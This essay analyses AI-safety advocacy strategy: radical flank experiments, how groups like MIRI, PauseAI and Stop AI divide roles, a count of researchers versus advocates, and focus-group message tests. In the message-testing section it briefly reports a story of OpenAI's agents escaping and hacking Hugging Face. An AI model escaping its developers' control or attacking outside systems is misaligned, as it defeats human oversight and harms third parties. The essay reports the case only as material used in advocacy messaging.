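Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about four points on average. A radical demand made no detectable difference. Results for support were similar in the animal rights experiment, where radical tactics raised it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

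The radical groups themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 3.9 to 3.0 when its tactics were radical, and from 4.5 to 2.5 when its demand was radical. The radical demand reduced support for the group more than radical tactics did, and it did not increase support for the moderate group.

This matters for AI because groups such as ControlAI make a radical demand by peaceful means. In these experiments, only radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, and a radical demand did not reduce it. The results therefore don't support the argument that calls for a ban make audits look reasonable, or cautious advocates' worry that such calls reduce support for moderate groups. Neither experiment tested a frightening claim about the world, such as that AI may kill everyone.

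### Why later studies disagree

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that radical protesters increased support for moderate ones in a British experiment about university catering (485 people). In an American experiment about fracking (455 people), radical protesters only reduced support for themselves. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that extreme protests had no benefit for a moderate climate group and reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax. But a study of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found no sign of harm to the wider movement.

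Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. The benefit that Simpson and colleagues found was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so an experiment with 455 people would usually miss it.

Surveys of real protests have similar limits. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the result in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

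A United Nations climate summit overlapped with the protests, so some people may have been following climate news more closely. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was also not associated with greater support for climate policies, and among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, it tended to be associated with less support. A moderate group could therefore gain supporters thanks to a radical one without getting closer to the law it wants.

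Whether radical protest helps or hurts moderate groups seems to depend on political leaning. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments, comparing Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches, with Last Generation, which blocks roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones.

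The benefit did not last. Over longer periods, coverage of Last Generation helped Fridays for Future less among left-leaning commenters than coverage of the moderate group itself did. People who comment on news articles are not typical voters, but the result should concern AI advocates who need support from both parties.

Opponents can also try to turn the effect negative by persuading people that the radicals and moderates are the same. Simpson and colleagues suspect this would work, but their experiments did not test it. British ministers tried it in 2023, when the energy secretary called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because both opposed new oil and gas licences (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*). Public opinion moved against a ban on licences that summer, mainly among Conservative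 voters, but had moved back by early 2025.

Berglund and colleagues think ministers' arguments about energy security caused the shift, since only 17 of the 250 people in their small survey knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. Labour won the next election and kept its policy, so the attack did no lasting damage. But a moderate AI group with only one chance to pass its bill might not have two years to recover from a similar attack.

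No experiment appears to have tested the radical flank effect on AI advocacy. The closest evidence is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters. When asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% chose standards and 21% the ban. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. Standards are evidently a popular middle position, but the poll can't show whether hearing about a ban makes them more popular. A pollster could test this by describing Sanders's bill to half the voters before asking everyone about standards.

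Officials may react to radical demands differently from the public. Two peers responded to talk of a superintelligence moratorium by proposing testing and audits. This is consistent with a positive flank effect, though they may have favoured audits already.

### Who carries which message on AI

Nobody planned the present division of labour among AI groups. It grew out of disagreements about tactics and about how much time is left.

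The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, chose the candid role. Until recently it had treated persuading the general public as a distraction. In 2024 it published a communications strategy whose goal was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI argued that people recognise political speech and automatically discount it, and hoped they would listen if it spoke bluntly.

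A critic replied that the experts who recommend careful speech presumably know this too, and that MIRI had said little about the risk of a backlash or of making AI a partisan issue. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen otherwise. The critic expected AI to develop more slowly and governments to act more forcefully than MIRI's defender did, and so saw less reason to gamble. The defender thought that slowly building connections suits ordinary political problems, but not one that needs several countries to act very fast. If quiet diplomacy is almost certain to fail, advocates lose little by being blunt, but MIRI would also be risking the reputations of groups that disagree with it.

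Some think tanks whose staff worry about catastrophe present themselves as mainstream institutions that cover many subjects. An advocate from the Center for AI Policy argued in 2025 that this approach fails because officials who believe this image have no special reason to call the think tank in an AI emergency, while those who see through it have a reason not to trust the think tank.

Street protesters have split over whether to break the law. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and keeps its protests legal. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, expelled two activists who wanted to break the law, and that they founded Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI's members have since protested repeatedly at OpenAI, and police have arrested one of the group's founders.

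Other organisers start with near-term harms. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the "symptoms" of a few investors and executives having too much unchecked power. John Sherman, who now runs the group GuardRail Now, says openly that extinction is his main concern but that advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination".

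### Three researchers for every advocate

The same advocate from the Center for AI Policy tried to count the people working on AI governance in the United States in 2025. The advocate used job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

The advocate admitted the count was rough. It relied on quick judgments about who worked on AI governance, and outsiders can't easily check it because the advocate kept the names private. The count also left out the ten staff of the advocate's own organisation, which was short of money and would have benefited if donors had moved their funds to advocacy. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about three to one. Some researchers also brief officials, but allowing for that changed the result only slightly.

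The advocate argues that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it does little good if there are few of them. A surveyor is useful to a thousand builders, but if only two people are building a house, neither should survey full-time. The comparison is fair for general papers about AI's future, but less so for the work of the few specialists who can turn a demand into a clause that a court could apply.

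Dividing the messages among organisations would have spread the advocates thinly. If the 56 or so advocates had split evenly among candid warnings, modest rules, protest and near harms, each role would have had about 14 people to reach 535 members of Congress and the American public. The count doesn't show which message each advocate carried.

### Blame for other groups' words

After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). He did not distinguish between groups. PauseAI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member. The suspect had asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

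Elmore was travelling to Washington that week for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, people asked her about the attack instead. PauseAI vets its volunteers and controls its messages to avoid this kind of association, but it had not vetted everyone in its public chat group. The Future of Life Institute, a much more established group, also condemned violence in a statement, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

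Funding also links the groups. The Future of Life Institute lobbies on AI policy and is PauseAI's largest single funder. Opponents who want to treat negotiators and protesters as one movement can point to a shared donor.

Moderate groups could make the contrast clearer by publicly stating where they disagree with the others, preferably before an incident. But the disagreement must be real. If a think tank's staff privately share MIRI's fears, they would mislead an official by calling MIRI extreme to win his trust. They could truthfully tell him that MIRI may be right about the danger, but that the case for their own audit bill doesn't depend on it.

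### Public pressure with expert drafting

PauseAI's experience lends some support to advocates who want the public to press for action while experts write the law. According to PauseAI, a member of the European Parliament said she agreed with the group but could not act without public support. This may have been true, but a politician could also say it to refuse politely.

The plan requires both sides to agree on a few provisions before the public starts paying attention. A good candidate is an off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which 86% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted. The public can understand it, and it is somewhat relevant to loss of control. Experts would then have to define which computers the switch must cover, who may order a shutdown and how often companies must test the switch.

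Suppose a company's lobbyists accept the switch but limit it to the public chatbot, exempting copies of the model that run inside the company. The experts would have to tell the organisers that day, and the organisers would have to get members to call legislators before the vote. People who barely know each other can't do this reliably. Most of the researchers in the 2025 count did not work on any particular bill.

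The arrangement can also fail if the public campaign demands something the experts won't draft, or if the experts give up the switch to stay welcome in the negotiations. Organisers can guard against this by publishing the provisions they will not trade away. Legislators would then know that if they removed one, the campaign would tell their voters.

### Starting narrow and widening later

Another proposal is for groups to begin with harms people already recognise and raise extinction later, either over several years or within a single conversation.

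Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a test of the quick version. In July and August 2026 the research firm played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. The message began with present problems such as jobs, children and data centres, then moved to catastrophe and finally to rules. In July the part about catastrophe cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

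In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules, although they still disliked "more regulation" as a general idea.

The groups were small, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the escape story may not be the only cause of the result. Nobody heard about catastrophe first, so the test can't show that the order helped. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may not need to mention it to win support for those rules.

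Widening a campaign over years is harder, because somebody has to decide when to do it. Parents who joined to protect children from chatbots may object when their organisation starts talking about superintelligence, and early donors may leave. A separate group could take over the wider campaign, but it would need the first group to share its contacts and vouch for it. The first group has good reason to refuse if it has spent three years assuring officials that it wants only modest rules. By then, those rules may also have made a stronger law harder to pass.

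An advocate can reduce these problems by announcing the later step at the start. She could ask for incident reports now and state publicly that she will seek a ban on releasing new models if the reports show an AI evading its developer's controls. Officials could then support the reporting rule knowing what might follow, and her members would know what they were joining. She would lose some allies who dislike the second step, but they would otherwise have left when she tried to take it.
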